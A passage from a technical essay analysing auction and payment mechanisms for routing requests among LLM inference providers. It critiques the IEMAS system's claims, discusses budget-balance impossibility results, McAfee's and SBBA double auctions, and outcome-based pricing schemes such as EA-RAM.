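|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRouter | 10.66 | 423 | 17.40 | 443 | 42.24 | 1,470 |
| GMTRouter | 11.95 | 342 | 25.30 | 473 | 44.37 | 372 |
| MFRouter | 10.51 | 415 | 15.37 | 306 | 39.10 | 389 |
| RouterDC | 9.53 | 358 | 19.44 | 405 | 34.18 | 2,140 |
| Random | 13.65 | 453 | 24.93 | 189 | 43.68 | 404 |
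| IEMAS | 6.94 | 355 | 15.87 | 162 | 28.69 | 284 |

IEMAS did well overall, but its headline numbers overstate its advantage. Liu and colleagues report that it cost about 35% less on CoQA than MFRouter, which they call the next most efficient method. But RouterDC was cheaper than MFRouter, and IEMAS cost only 27% less than RouterDC. On QuAC, MFRouter was about 3% cheaper than IEMAS.

The abstract also reports delays up to 2.9 times shorter. This matches the comparison on QuAC with GMTRouter, the slowest method there. Random routing, which uses no information, came within 27 milliseconds of IEMAS on the same dataset, and GMTRouter was slightly faster than IEMAS on CoQA.

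Cache reuse accounts for part of the savings. On CoQA, IEMAS reused 80% of what it could have from the cache, compared with 53% for the next-best method. On HotpotQA, it reused only 9% but still cost 16% less than RouterDC, so most of that saving probably came from choosing cheaper providers.

These results don't depend on the payments. If clients are honest, the hub makes the same assignments whether it charges VCG payments, a flat fee or nothing. The tests therefore measure the predictors and the matching, and they compare a method that tracks caches with methods that weren't designed to.

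Operators who own all their machines get similar benefits without an auction. In *CacheRoute*, Cheng (2026) served a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 60 GPUs, with traffic modelled on a customer-support service. Ordinary load balancing achieved a cache hit rate of 64%. Always sending each business's requests to the same machines raised it to 87%, and planning the placement by expected load raised it to 93%. *DLB* (2026) describes a load balancer that keeps a session on the same group of servers only while the expected delay there, minus the time the cache saves, is shorter than the delay at the best alternative.

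A high hit rate doesn't guarantee fast service either. When Cheng always sent a business to the same machines, queues built up at the busiest ones. At 100 requests per second, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 8.5 seconds for a first token, compared with 5.7 seconds under ordinary load balancing. IEMAS reports typical delays, which can be short even when a minority of clients wait much longer.

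A fairer test of what the auction adds would compare VCG payments with a flat fee, using the same predictors and matching for both and letting clients misreport their values.

### What does the client report?

IEMAS presents a theorem that clients do best to report their true values. But the hub calculates those values itself from its predictions of latency and quality. In the test system, the client program attaches four labels to a request, which identify the experiment, the dialogue, the turn and the source of the text. None of them gives the value of an answer, so clients don't report a value that they could misstate.

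In a real market, clients would have to tell the hub something about their preferences, such as how much they would pay for a better answer and how much each second of delay costs them. The hub could combine these reports with its predictions. If the predictions are right, the VCG proof still applies, because each client's report supplies the only information about its value that the hub lacks.

If the predictions are wrong, an honest client can do worse than one that misreports. Suppose the hub overestimates the quality of S1's answers for A and values them at 12 instead of 10. A then gets S1, pays 8 and gains 2, exactly as if it had exaggerated. It would do better to understate how much it cares about quality, which would cancel the hub's error. Over 20 turns of dialogue, the predictors' normalised mean absolute errors were 0.101 for latency, 0.090 for cost and 0.069 for quality. Errors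 of that size matter little when one assignment is clearly best, but they could change the outcome in a close case like this one.

The hub also has to find out how good the answers were. In the tests, it compared them with the datasets' correct answers, which an open market wouldn't have for most requests. There, the hub would probably have to ask clients to rate the answers, and they could falsify their ratings too.

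This could be a serious problem, because IEMAS uses one set of predictors per provider for all clients. Suppose A complains about S2's answers until the hub lowers every client's estimated value there by 2. A still gets S2, because that is still the best assignment. But C's estimated net value at S2 is now zero, so C appears to lose nothing when A takes S2. A's payment falls from 3 to 1, and its gain rises from 3 to 5. The VCG proof requires that A cannot influence W<sub>−A</sub>, but A can influence it through the shared ratings.

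Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate each agent's costs from that agent's answers alone. The planner shows each agent pairs of outcomes and asks which one it prefers, so agents never state a number. It then computes VCG payments from the estimated costs. With high probability, the most an agent can gain by answering dishonestly shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of questions per agent, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. An honest agent may also lose up to that amount. The result assumes that costs depend linearly on known features of the outcome.

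For inference, this approach would mean asking a client whether it prefers, for example, a good answer in ten seconds or a passable one in two. The hub would learn more slowly than IEMAS does, because it couldn't apply one client's ratings to another. A client may also not know its own preferences in advance. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2020) handles this case by repeating the auction over many rounds.

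Liu and colleagues simulated dishonest bidding. Over 100 auction rounds, they compared an honest bidder with one that always bid too high, one that always bid too low and one that bid at random around its true value. The honest bidder's total profit grew steadily, and the others earned less. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that honesty is a dominant strategy, but testing three simple ways of lying can't establish that; only the proof can, within the limits already described.

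The simulation may not have tested the theorem. Liu and colleagues call the bidders "agents", their usual word for providers, and the theorem doesn't cover providers. They also say that dishonest bidders were penalized for deviations in performance, but the VCG formula contains no such penalties. Under that formula, many lies have no effect, such as A reporting 11 instead of 10 for S1, so a dishonest bidder should often do as well as an honest one in a given round.

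LLM agents may not be honest even when honesty is provably their best strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), whether LLM agents bid truthfully in a sealed-bid VCG auction depended on the model.

### Dividing the pool among hubs

A single hub would scale poorly to a large pool, because the time needed to solve the matching grows faster than the number of requests and providers. IEMAS therefore divides providers among several hubs beforehand by specialisation, model size and benchmark scores. A simple classifier sends each request to one hub based on the request's subject and service requirements, and that hub runs the auction among its own providers. The hubs periodically publish their prices, free capacity and summaries of their cache contents.

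Liu and colleagues tested this division with 100 providers and 200 simultaneous tasks. As they added hubs, the matching took much less time to solve and welfare fell only slightly. They also compared ways of grouping. Putting both tasks and providers in matching groups did about as well as one large mixed market. When only one side was grouped, too many tasks competed for the strongest providers, welfare fell, and more clients ended up with a loss.

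Those losses are odd, because an honest client can't lose under exact VCG payments, however the hubs divide the market. Some answers may have turned out to be worth less than the hub had predicted, which is a more likely explanation than the one Liu and colleagues give. They attribute the losses to differences among providers and cite an impossibility theorem about the properties that a mechanism can combine, but when costs are known, VCG payments both protect honest clients from losses and cover the costs.

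Dividing the pool also gives clients something new to misreport. One way to keep VCG payments truthful without searching every assignment is to search a smaller set exactly. *Single Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (2010) describes this technique and its main condition, that the designer must fix the smaller set without using any knowledge of the agents' values. A fixed division of requests among hubs would meet this condition. The classifier in IEMAS might not, because it uses service requirements, which clients report themselves.

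Suppose S1 and S2 belong to different hubs, and the classifier sends A and B to S1's hub and C to S2's. A wins S1 and displaces B, so it pays 2 + 7 = 9 and gains 1. If A misdescribes its request and gets into S2's hub, it displaces C, pays 3 and gains 3. B can then use S1, so total welfare rises from 10 to 12. A client's gain in any hub equals what it adds to that hub's welfare, so when one client switches hubs and the others stay put, its gain changes by the same amount as total welfare.

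B is also tempted to switch. It gets nothing in S1's hub, but if it switched alone, it would win S2 from C and gain 1. If A and B both switch, however, S1 is idle and all three clients compete for S2. A wins, and welfare drops from 10 to 5.

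## What changes when providers' costs are private too?

When the hub knows providers' costs, it can pay each provider its cost and only needs to set a price that gets clients to report truthfully. When costs are private, the hub also needs a price that gets providers to report truthfully, and this is usually higher than the price for clients.

Take one client who values an answer at 10 and one provider who can produce it for 4. The hub can't observe either number, but it should arrange the trade whenever the value exceeds the cost. To keep the client honest, it has to charge a price that the client's report can't change. That price is the lowest value the client could have reported and still got the answer, which is the provider's cost of 4. The provider has to receive its critical payment, the highest cost it could have reported and still made the sale, which is the client's value of 10.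 The hub collects 4 and pays out 10, so it is short by 6, the whole gain from the trade.

A single price of 7 would balance the budget, but the hub can't safely set it from the reports. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016) explain in *SBBA* that if it did, the provider could report a higher cost, such as 8.5. The trade would still look worthwhile, so the hub would have to go ahead and pay at least 8.5. The client could similarly push the price down by reporting a lower value.

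Competition narrows the gap between the two prices but doesn't close it. Suppose three clients value a slot at 10, 8 and 3, and three providers with one slot each have costs of 3, 4 and 15. All the slots are equally good. The two worthwhile trades produce total welfare of (10 + 8) − (3 + 4) = 11.

Without the client at 10, the best total would be 8 − 3 = 5. With that client present, everyone else's share of the 11 is 1, so the client's VCG payment is the difference, 4. The client at 8 also pays 4. Without the provider at 3, the best total would be 10 − 4 = 6. With that provider present, everyone else's share, before payments, is 11 + 3 = 14, so the provider receives the difference, 8. The provider at 4 also receives 8. Clients pay 8 in total and providers receive 16, leaving a deficit of 8. Any single price from 4 to 8 would balance supply and demand in this market, but VCG charges clients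 the lowest of these prices and pays providers the highest.

The same thing happens in the earlier example with S1 and S2, where clients paid 10, the providers' costs came to 3 and the hub kept 7. VCG payments to the providers would be 9 and 5, so the hub would lose 4. IEMAS, a double auction (one in which both buyers and sellers submit prices), avoids this deficit by assuming that providers report their costs honestly, so it is provably truthful only for clients. Liu and colleagues say the hub could define "symmetric payments" for providers when needed, but, as the example shows, the hub could then run a deficit. The price-and-quality auction of Artola Velasco and colleagues covers only the providers' side.

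### Could another truthful rule balance the budget?

Two impossibility theorems bear on this question, and they rest on quite different assumptions.

In 1977 the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied joint decisions, such as whether to build a bridge, by agents with quasilinear utility. Yi, Wang and Li (2018), in *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments*, credit them with two results. First, if agents might have any preferences at all, only VCG payments make honesty a dominant strategy and always lead to the best decision. VCG payments here include versions that add a fee or rebate that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. Second, no version of these payments sums to exactly zero in every case.

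The imbalance can be a surplus as well as a deficit. A surplus is also a failure, because the agents have to give up money that nobody in the group receives. *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions* (Walker, 1980) showed that such failures occur "virtually everywhere".

Each client in an inference market cares only about its own slot, which limits the preferences it can have. Holmstrom (1979) proved that VCG payments are still the only option for many limited sets of preferences, including all convex ones, where any mixture of two possible preferences is also possible. A client whose value could lie anywhere in some range meets this condition.

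The hub can't recover its missing 6 by charging the client a fee to take part. Whatever the provider's cost is, the client's value might be lower, and the client would then owe the fee without getting an answer. An honest client could therefore lose by joining. The same argument rules out a fee for the provider. So with one client and one provider, a truthful and individually rational mechanism that makes every worthwhile trade needs a subsidy at least as large as the gain from the trade.

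Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether a weaker kind of truthfulness would help. They considered one seller and one buyer of a single indivisible item, both risk-neutral. Each knows its own cost or value and treats the other's as an independent random draw. The draws come from two overlapping ranges, and every part of each range has positive probability. Honesty has to be the best choice only on average, assuming the other side is honest, and each side must expect not to lose once it knows its own number. Even so, no mechanism makes exactly the worthwhile trades without outside money. The smallest subsidy that would be enough, on average, is

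∫ F(t) × (1 − G(t)) dt

where F(t) is the probability that the provider's cost is below t, and G(t) is the same for the client's value. The integral runs from the client's lowest possible value to the provider's highest possible cost.

*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) derives the expected gain from trade as the integral of the same expression over all t. If costs and values cover the same range, the smallest subsidy therefore equals the expected gain. VCG payments require the same subsidy, so weakening the truthfulness requirement does not reduce it here.

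| | Green and Laffont | Myerson and Satterthwaite |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A joint decision by a group of agents | One seller, one buyer, one item |
| Possible preferences | Any at all | Independent draws from overlapping ranges |
| When honesty must be best | Whatever the others report | On average, if the other side is honest |
| Individual rationality | Not required | Required on average |
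| Budget | Payments sum to exactly zero | No outside subsidy |

Liu and colleagues cite Green and Laffont for the result that truthfulness, individual rationality, budget balance and the highest welfare cannot all be achieved together. According to Yi and colleagues, Green and Laffont's 1977 theorem does not involve individual rationality. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does involve all four properties, but it covers only one buyer and one seller.

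If a provider's cost is 1 when it is idle and 4 when it is busy, and a client values an answer at either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces a trade exactly when one is worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite use these numbers to show that their theorem fails if costs and values in between are impossible. The theorem holds again if even a small probability is spread over the whole of both ranges.

In an inference market, the two sides' private information could also be correlated, for example if clients become more impatient at the hours when providers are busiest. McAfee describes earlier work in which such a correlation makes efficient trade possible, using participation charges that depend on the other side's information. To set these charges, the hub would have to know how the two sides' information is related. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) presents another exception,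 which drops the assumption of quasilinear utility.

### Giving up the least valuable trade

McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, avoids the deficit by sometimes giving up one worthwhile trade. The hub sorts clients' reported values from high to low (b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, …) and providers' reported costs from low to high (s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, …). Let k be the number of worthwhile trades, so that b<sub>k</sub> is at least s<sub>k</sub> but the next client's value is below the next provider's cost. The hub uses that next pair to propose a price:

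p = (b<sub>k+1</sub> + s<sub>k+1</sub>)/2

If p lies between s<sub>k</sub> and b<sub>k</sub>, all k trades go ahead at p. If it doesn't, or if there is no next pair, the hub drops the trade between client k and provider k. The remaining clients each pay b<sub>k</sub>, the remaining providers each receive s<sub>k</sub>, and the hub keeps the difference.

In the example, k is 2 and p is (3 + 15)/2 = 9, which is more than the client at 8 would pay, so the hub drops the trade between that client and the provider at 4. The client at 10 pays 8, the provider at 3 receives 4, and the hub keeps 4. Welfare is 7 instead of 11, but nobody has to subsidize the market.

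The client at 8 might report 12 to avoid being excluded. The second-highest report would then be 10, so a price of 9 would be acceptable and both trades would go ahead. The client would pay 9 for an answer worth 8. The provider at 4 could win a request by reporting a cost of 2, but it would receive only 3. *Concurrent Auctions Across The Supply Chain* (2011), a study of linked double auctions, bases its proof of truthfulness on the fact that all winners trade at critical values.

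If a fourth provider joins with a cost of 9, the proposed price becomes (3 + 9)/2 = 6, both worthwhile trades go ahead, and welfare returns to 11. The new provider serves nobody, but its report lets the hub set a price that no trading agent can influence. *Efficient Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information* (2020) cites work on how many traders a market must add before a variant of McAfee's rule beats the best possible outcome in the original market.

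The dropped trade is the least valuable of the k worthwhile ones, so it accounts for at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. The loss is at most half of that welfare when there are two worthwhile trades, and at most 1% when there are a hundred. This limit holds for any values and costs, and the hub needs no information about how likely they are.

The actual loss is often much smaller. Suppose ten clients have values of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, and ten providers have costs from 1 to 10. The five worthwhile trades gain 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, so dropping the last would lose only 4% of welfare. McAfee's rule keeps it here, because the proposed price of 5.5 is acceptable to the five clients and five providers in these trades.

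At the other extreme, a single client and a single provider can never trade under the rule. This could be a problem even in a large inference pool, because k counts only trades in interchangeable slots. If clients need a particular model or a minimum quality, the pool may consist of many small markets.

Segal-Halevi and colleagues describe an extension to markets in different places, where moving goods between them has a cost. The hub finds the best set of trades with a min-cost flow algorithm, much as IEMAS does, and then removes the least efficient deal. For inference, the transport cost could represent the extra expense of serving a request in a less suitable part of the pool, but it would have to depend only on the two parts of the pool involved, not on the request.

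McAfee's rule also assumes that each provider has one slot. A provider with several could use its report for one slot to influence the price of another, as provider A did earlier by hiding a slot. *MUDA* (2017) presents a truthful double auction for traders with several units that leaves no deficit or surplus.

### Who gets the surplus?

A hub that keeps the difference between what clients pay and what providers receive may take most of the gain from trade. In one of a family of examples from Segal-Halevi and colleagues, nine clients value a slot at 10 and a tenth client values it at 9.9, while nine providers have a cost of 0 and a tenth provider has a cost of 0.1. McAfee's rule makes nine trades worth 90 in total. Clients pay 9.9 per slot, providers receive 0.1, and the hub keeps 88.2 in total. The traders share the remaining 1.8, so they might well move to another hub.

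The surplus can also give the hub a reason to keep the market small. When the provider with a cost of 9 joined the three-client market, welfare rose by 4 and the hub's income fell from 4 to zero.

Segal-Halevi and colleagues' mechanism, SBBA, uses a single price, the lower of s<sub>k+1</sub> and b<sub>k</sub>. If the price is s<sub>k+1</sub>, all k trades go ahead. Otherwise client k drops out and a lottery removes one of the k cheapest providers. In the three-client market the price is 8, the client at 10 gets a slot, and the providers at 3 and 4 have equal chances of serving it. If the hub always chose the cheaper provider, the one at 4 could report less than 3, get the job and still receive 8. The lottery removes this incentive to underreport, but half the time the more expensive provider does the work.

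The hub could also choose at random between VCG and a rule that drops a trade, so that the deficits and surpluses cancel on average. Here it would use VCG a third of the time and McAfee's rule otherwise. It has to set those odds beforehand, from what it knows about likely values and costs, because agents could manipulate odds that depended on their reports.

| Rule | Welfare | Gain to clients and providers | Hub's balance |
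|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 11 | 19 | −8 |
| McAfee's rule | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| SBBA (average) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| VCG one time in three, otherwise McAfee's rule (average) | 8.33 | 8.33 | 0 |

### Subsidies, bargaining and fixed prices

A subsidy transfers money without directly reducing welfare, so someone who benefits from the pool might be willing to pay it. *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Green and Laffont, 1977), which is not the paper with the theorem, discusses recovering subsidies through lump-sum charges. If the charges don't change incentives, their only drawback is their effect on the distribution of income. A government might be able to impose such charges, but agents in an open pool could leave instead of paying.

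A similar limitation remains when honesty only has to be best on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite a mechanism by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that achieves the highest welfare without a subsidy under this weaker requirement, but some agents expect to lose by taking part and would stay away if they could.

If agents are free to leave and no subsidy is available, they must forgo some worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate how many for a value and a cost that are each equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. The results below use a range of 0 to 12.

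| Rule | When a trade happens | Chance of a trade | Expected welfare | Hub's expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade | Value exceeds cost | 50% | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Best rule without a subsidy | Value exceeds cost by at least 3 | 28% | 1.69 | 0 |
| Fixed price of 6 | Value is above 6 and cost is below 6 | 25% | 1.50 | 0 |
| Hub maximizes its profit | Value exceeds cost by at least 6 | 12.5% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

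A simple bargaining game achieves the best result possible without a subsidy. The client and the provider each name a price, and if the client's is higher, they trade at the average. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, neither is honest. A provider with a cost of 3 asks for 5, and a client with a value of 9 offers 7, so they trade at 6. But a client with a value of 5 would offer only 4.33, and no trade would happen even though the client's value exceeds the provider's cost. The equilibrium also requires both sides to have correct beliefs about each other.

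With more traders, this game becomes the k-double auction, in which everyone trades at one market-clearing price (its k is unrelated to the k in McAfee's rule). Satterthwaite and Williams prove in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism* that, as the market grows, this auction's worst-case loss shrinks at least as fast as that of any mechanism that is Bayesian truthful, is individually rational and balances its budget on average. In their numerical tests, the auction was close to the best possible with two, four or eight traders on each side.

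A fixed price is the easiest rule for agents to understand. The hub sets the price without looking at reports, and each side accepts or refuses. McAfee proves that a fixed price achieves at least half of the possible gains from trade if the client's median value is above the provider's median cost and the price lies between them. The hub needs reasonable estimates of both medians, which could be hard to keep current because inference costs change with load. McAfee also finds that the share of gains lost to private information tends to be largest when costs are high relative to values and there is little to gain from trade.

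### Refusing trades to pay less

The rules so far aim for high welfare, but a client may care more about its own bill. Say a client values an answer at 8, and a provider's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Offering 8 would bring about every worthwhile trade, but the client would gain nothing. If it offers p instead, its expected gain is

(8 − p) × p/10

which is highest at p = 4. The client then expects to gain 1.6, but it loses every trade in which the provider's cost is between 4 and 8. Expected welfare falls from 3.2 to 2.4.

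The client does this because a higher offer has two effects. It attracts providers with slightly higher costs, and it also pays more to providers who would have accepted less. Including a provider with cost c therefore costs the client more than c. Economists call the full amount the virtual cost:

virtual cost = c + F(c)/f(c)

Here F(c) is the probability that the provider's cost is below c, and f(c) is the probability density at c. In the example, the virtual cost is 2c, so the client buys only if 2c is at most 8.

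When several providers compete, this rule can also give the work to one whose cost is not the lowest. Suppose P's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10, and Q's any value from 4 to 6. If P's cost is 4 and Q's is 5, their virtual costs are 8 and 6. A client that values the answer at 10 and wants to minimize its expected payment chooses Q, although P could do the work for less.

The client gains from this policy when P's cost is low. If P's cost is 2, an ordinary second-price auction would pay it Q's cost of 5. Under the virtual-cost rule, P has to report less than 3 to beat Q, so it receives only 3. Both providers still do best by reporting honestly, but the client needs to know how likely each of their possible costs is, and each provider must already know its own cost.

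A hub that maximizes its profit treats both sides this way. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that it should trade only when the client's virtual value is at least the provider's virtual cost. The virtual value is the client's value minus an allowance for what the hub can't extract from clients with higher values. If the client's value v and the provider's cost c are both between 0 and 12, the virtual value is 2v − 12 and the virtual cost is 2c, so the hub should trade only when v exceeds c by at least 6.

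If the client's value is 11 and the provider's cost is 3, the client pays 9, the provider receives 5 and the hub keeps 4. If the value is 9 and the cost is 4, the hub refuses the trade and the pool misses out on a gain of 5. Myerson and Satterthwaite's calculation assumes that the client and the provider have no other way to trade.

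## How can a provider be made to report its own quality truthfully?

Providers differ both in their costs and in how often their answers are right, but McAfee's rule and the other mechanisms for private costs treat all slots as equally good. The price-and-quality auction of Artola Velasco and colleagues accounted for differences in quality by measuring a sample of the winner's answers. A hub can also settle each request according to whether its answer succeeded.

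Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 to a client and a wrong one is worth nothing. Provider A answers correctly with probability 0.9 at a cost of 3, and provider B answers correctly with probability 0.6 at a cost of 1. Each pays its cost even if its answer is wrong. A's expected contribution to welfare is 9 − 3 = 6 and B's is 6 − 1 = 5, so the request should go to A.

A second-price auction on cost alone would give it to B. The hub therefore has to ask each provider for its chance of success as well, and rank providers by

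score = (value of success × claimed probability) − claimed cost

The obvious extension of the second-price rule pays the winner the value it promises, minus the runner-up's score. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, point out that under this rule every provider does best to claim certainty, whatever its real chances. If A and B are both honest, A wins and receives 9 − 5 = 4, for a profit of 1. But if B claims to be certain of success, its score rises to 9 and it wins. It then receives 10 − 6 = 4 for work that costs it 1, and the client gains 2 instead of 5.

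Unlike in the cost auction, the payment to B here depends on B's own claim. If the hub removes that claim from the payment calculation, it needs something else that reflects B's quality.

### Paying by the outcome

Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2002), in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty*, replace the claimed probability with what actually happens. They call the approach fault tolerant mechanism design, which is also the title of their 2008 journal article. The provider with the highest score wins. If V is the value of success and H is the runner-up's score (or zero, if no other provider has a positive score), the winner receives

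V − H if it succeeds, and −H if it fails.

A negative payment means the winner owes H. In the example, A wins, receives 5 on success and pays 5 on failure. Its expected payment is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4, so it expects a profit of 1 after its cost of 3. If B claims 0.9, it wins with a score of 8, receives 4 on success and pays 6 on failure. Its expected payment is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, so it expects to lose its cost of 1.

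For a provider with true probability p and true cost c, the expected profit from winning is

pV − c − H

A winning provider's expected profit is its true score minus the best rival's score, neither of which depends on its own report. As in the cost auction, an honest report therefore wins exactly when winning is profitable. However, because only the score matters, A could report a success probability of 0.8 and a cost of 2 without changing anything. The hub learns that A has a score of 6 but can't be sure how often A fails.

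| Reports | Winner | Winner receives on success | Winner pays on failure | Winner's expected profit | Client's gain | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B claims 0.9 | B | 4 | 6 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| A claims 0.7 | B | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The client gains 5 whether or not A succeeds. If A succeeds, the client pays 5 for an answer worth 10; if A fails, the client gets no answer and A pays it 5. The provider in effect insures the client against failure. Porter and colleagues use this to show that the client never loses. They add that a provider has no reason to win a request and then skip the work. Here, A would save 3 but give up 9 in expected payments.

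Truthful reporting is harder to secure when requests depend on each other. Porter and colleagues prove that with at least two providers and two tasks, no mechanism can be truthful and efficient and also protect both the providers and the client from expected losses if one task can start only after another has succeeded, as is often the case in agent workflows. The same holds if the client values only certain combinations of tasks. Suppose a program is worth 10 to the client once it is written and tested, but only one provider can write it and only another can test it. If either provider is missing, the client gets nothing, so each adds close to 10 in value and can demand that much, and the client pays nearly twice what the program is worth. When one task must precede another, Porter and colleagues can still make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that it is each provider's best choice as long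 as the others are honest too.

### Deposits and risk

A's expected profit of 1 is an average over successes, which earn it 2 after costs, and failures, which lose it 8. If failures are independent, A has a 7% chance of an overall loss after ten requests and less than a 0.1% chance after a hundred. A large provider can absorb the occasional loss, but a small one may not be able to. Failures would also be strongly correlated if a faulty update spoiled a whole day's answers.

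The hub also has to collect the money. A provider that owes 5 can leave the pool instead of paying, so the hub would need a deposit. If A works on 100 such requests at once, it could owe up to 500, which is more than the 300 it spends serving them. Providers with little capital would have to turn work away.

A smaller deposit can make lying profitable again. Suppose the hub can collect at most 2 after a failure. If B claims 0.9, it receives 4 on success and pays 2 on failure, so its expected profit is 0.6. In this example, the lie is profitable whenever the limit is below 3.5.

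Porter and colleagues note that if the hub pays for successes and never charges for failures, and attempts cost nothing, every provider claims it is certain to succeed because it has nothing to lose. When attempts are costly, a provider at least risks its own cost. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) describes such a contract, under which a provider breaks even at a price of c/p, which is 3.33 for A and 1.67 for B. If the lowest price wins, the request goes to B and the pool loses 1. The contract works perfectly in the *MarketBench* model because each provider knows in advance whether it will succeed. Providers that would fail stay out, and the cheapest of the others is the right choice.

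Porter and colleagues state that a hub that could verify costs after the work could also rescale the payments to make the possible losses more reasonable. For example, it could reimburse A's cost of 3 and pass on only a tenth of the remaining gain or loss, so that A earned 0.2 on success and lost 0.8 on failure. A's best report would stay the same. But outsiders can't easily check an inference provider's costs.

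### Who says whether the answer succeeded?

The outcome rule requires someone to judge whether each answer succeeded, and often only the client can. Under the payments above, a client that settles directly with A pays 5 if it reports a success and receives 5 if it reports a failure, so it gains 10 by reporting a good answer as a failure.

*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) studies the more general problem in which one agent's value depends on what another agent knows, as the client's value depends on A's chance of success. Earlier work had found efficient mechanisms impossible in such cases, but implicitly assumed that payments are final before agents can observe what the outcome is worth to them. Mezzetti showed that an efficient mechanism exists if agents can observe this first. The agents report what they know, and the mechanism picks an outcome. The agents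 then observe what the outcome is worth to them and report that value, and the mechanism sets the payments.

In the example, the hub could charge the client a flat 4 and settle with A according to the client's verdict. The client then gains nothing from either a false verdict or an honest one. The hub loses 1 on each success and gains 9 on each failure, so it breaks even on average if A's claim of 0.9 is right. Because the hub would profit from declaring failures, it would be a poor judge of the answers.

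Honesty in both rounds of Mezzetti's mechanism is only an equilibrium, and agents may not want to take part. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) examines one seller and one buyer whose values each depend partly on the other's information. In the paper's main example, Mezzetti's mechanism never guarantees that both are willing to join. The paper presents another two-round mechanism that does, as long as the buyer's value doesn't depend too much on the seller's information relative to how much the seller's value depends on the buyer's information. Inference probably doesn't meet this condition, because a client's value depends heavily on the provider's quality, while a provider's cost depends little on what the client knows.

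The two sides can also disagree in good faith. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of a contractor that reports a high success rate because it considers its images good enough for a film, but the client does not. They suggest combining everyone's opinion of each provider, but this creates a new way to cheat. In their example, two providers work at no cost, a success is worth 1, and averaged opinions put their chances of success at 0.7 and 0.8. If the first provider rates the second at zero, the first wins the job and expects to gain 0.1. To prevent this, they also base the losers' pay on the winner's outcome, so that each provider shares in the success and wants the best candidate to win.

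### The Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism

An automatic evaluator could take the client's place, but it will sometimes be wrong. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, analyse the outcome rule under this condition. (They are a different team from the one that audited services for needlessly long answers.) Their mechanism, EA-RAM, allows for errors by the providers and by the evaluator, and keeps three probabilities apart:

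- p, the chance that the answer really meets the client's need
- h, the chance that the evaluator accepts it
- g, the provider's own estimate of the chance that the evaluator accepts it

Each provider submits an acceptance probability and a cost. The hub computes V × probability − cost for each provider and gives the request to the one with the highest positive score. It then checks the answer with an evaluator that it fixed and announced before the bidding. The winner receives V − H if the evaluator accepts the answer and owes H if it doesn't. The losers receive nothing. These payments are the same as Porter and colleagues', except that they depend on the evaluator's verdict instead of the true outcome.

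Chen and colleagues prove that submitting a score of Vg − c is a dominant strategy for a provider, meaning that by its own estimate it can do no better, whatever the highest rival score is. However, the hub learns only this combined score, not the provider's honest probability and cost separately. The score also reflects what the provider thinks the evaluator will accept, so a provider that knows the evaluator favours long answers will truthfully bid high and write long answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that providers may optimize for the evaluator instead of the user's need.

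The proof also assumes that the provider would learn nothing new about its own chances from rivals' scores. This assumption can fail, because low scores from strong rivals may mean that a request is harder than it looks. If learning H could shift the provider's estimate by at most δ, the provider can gain at most Vδ by misreporting. With V = 10 and δ = 0.05, the maximum gain is 0.5, half of what A expects to earn.

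The client no longer has a guaranteed gain. Its expected gain is now

H + V(p − h)

If A's answers are right 90% of the time but the evaluator accepts 95% of them, the client expects 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. When there is no serious runner-up, H is close to zero and even a slightly lenient evaluator costs the client money. Chen and colleagues show that the client is safe on average if H is large enough to cover the evaluator's error, or if the evaluator tends to be too strict with winners.

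They also bound the welfare lost by choosing the wrong provider. In their model, a provider's chance of success depends on its ability relative to the difficulty of the request. The loss is at most 2VL(M<sub>post</sub> + M<sub>ante</sub>), where L is the steepest rate at which that chance can change and the two M terms measure the size of the evaluator's and the providers' errors. This bound is loose. In their simulation, V is 20, the best provider contributes 5.25, and abilities run from 1 to 4.5. With these values, the bound exceeds the best provider's entire contribution once the errors add up to about half a unit of ability. The simulated loss stayed small when providers accounted for the evaluator's errors and grew sharply when they ignored them.

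Chen and colleagues ran a test on real models using RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers and costs for 11 older LLMs, including GPT-4, Claude-v2 and Mixtral-8x7B. They gave each model a small neural network that predicted its success from the question alone, and gave the hub another that judged the answer after seeing it. The baselines were five centralized routers: EmbedLLM, IRT-Router, RouteLLM, FrugalGPT and Cascade Routing. The scores are average quality over a shared range of costs, multiplied by 100. In the last column, each provider also used the results of similar questions from the training data.

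| Dataset | Best baseline | EA-RAM | EA-RAM with similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (coding) | 77.5 | 80.5 | 82.1 |
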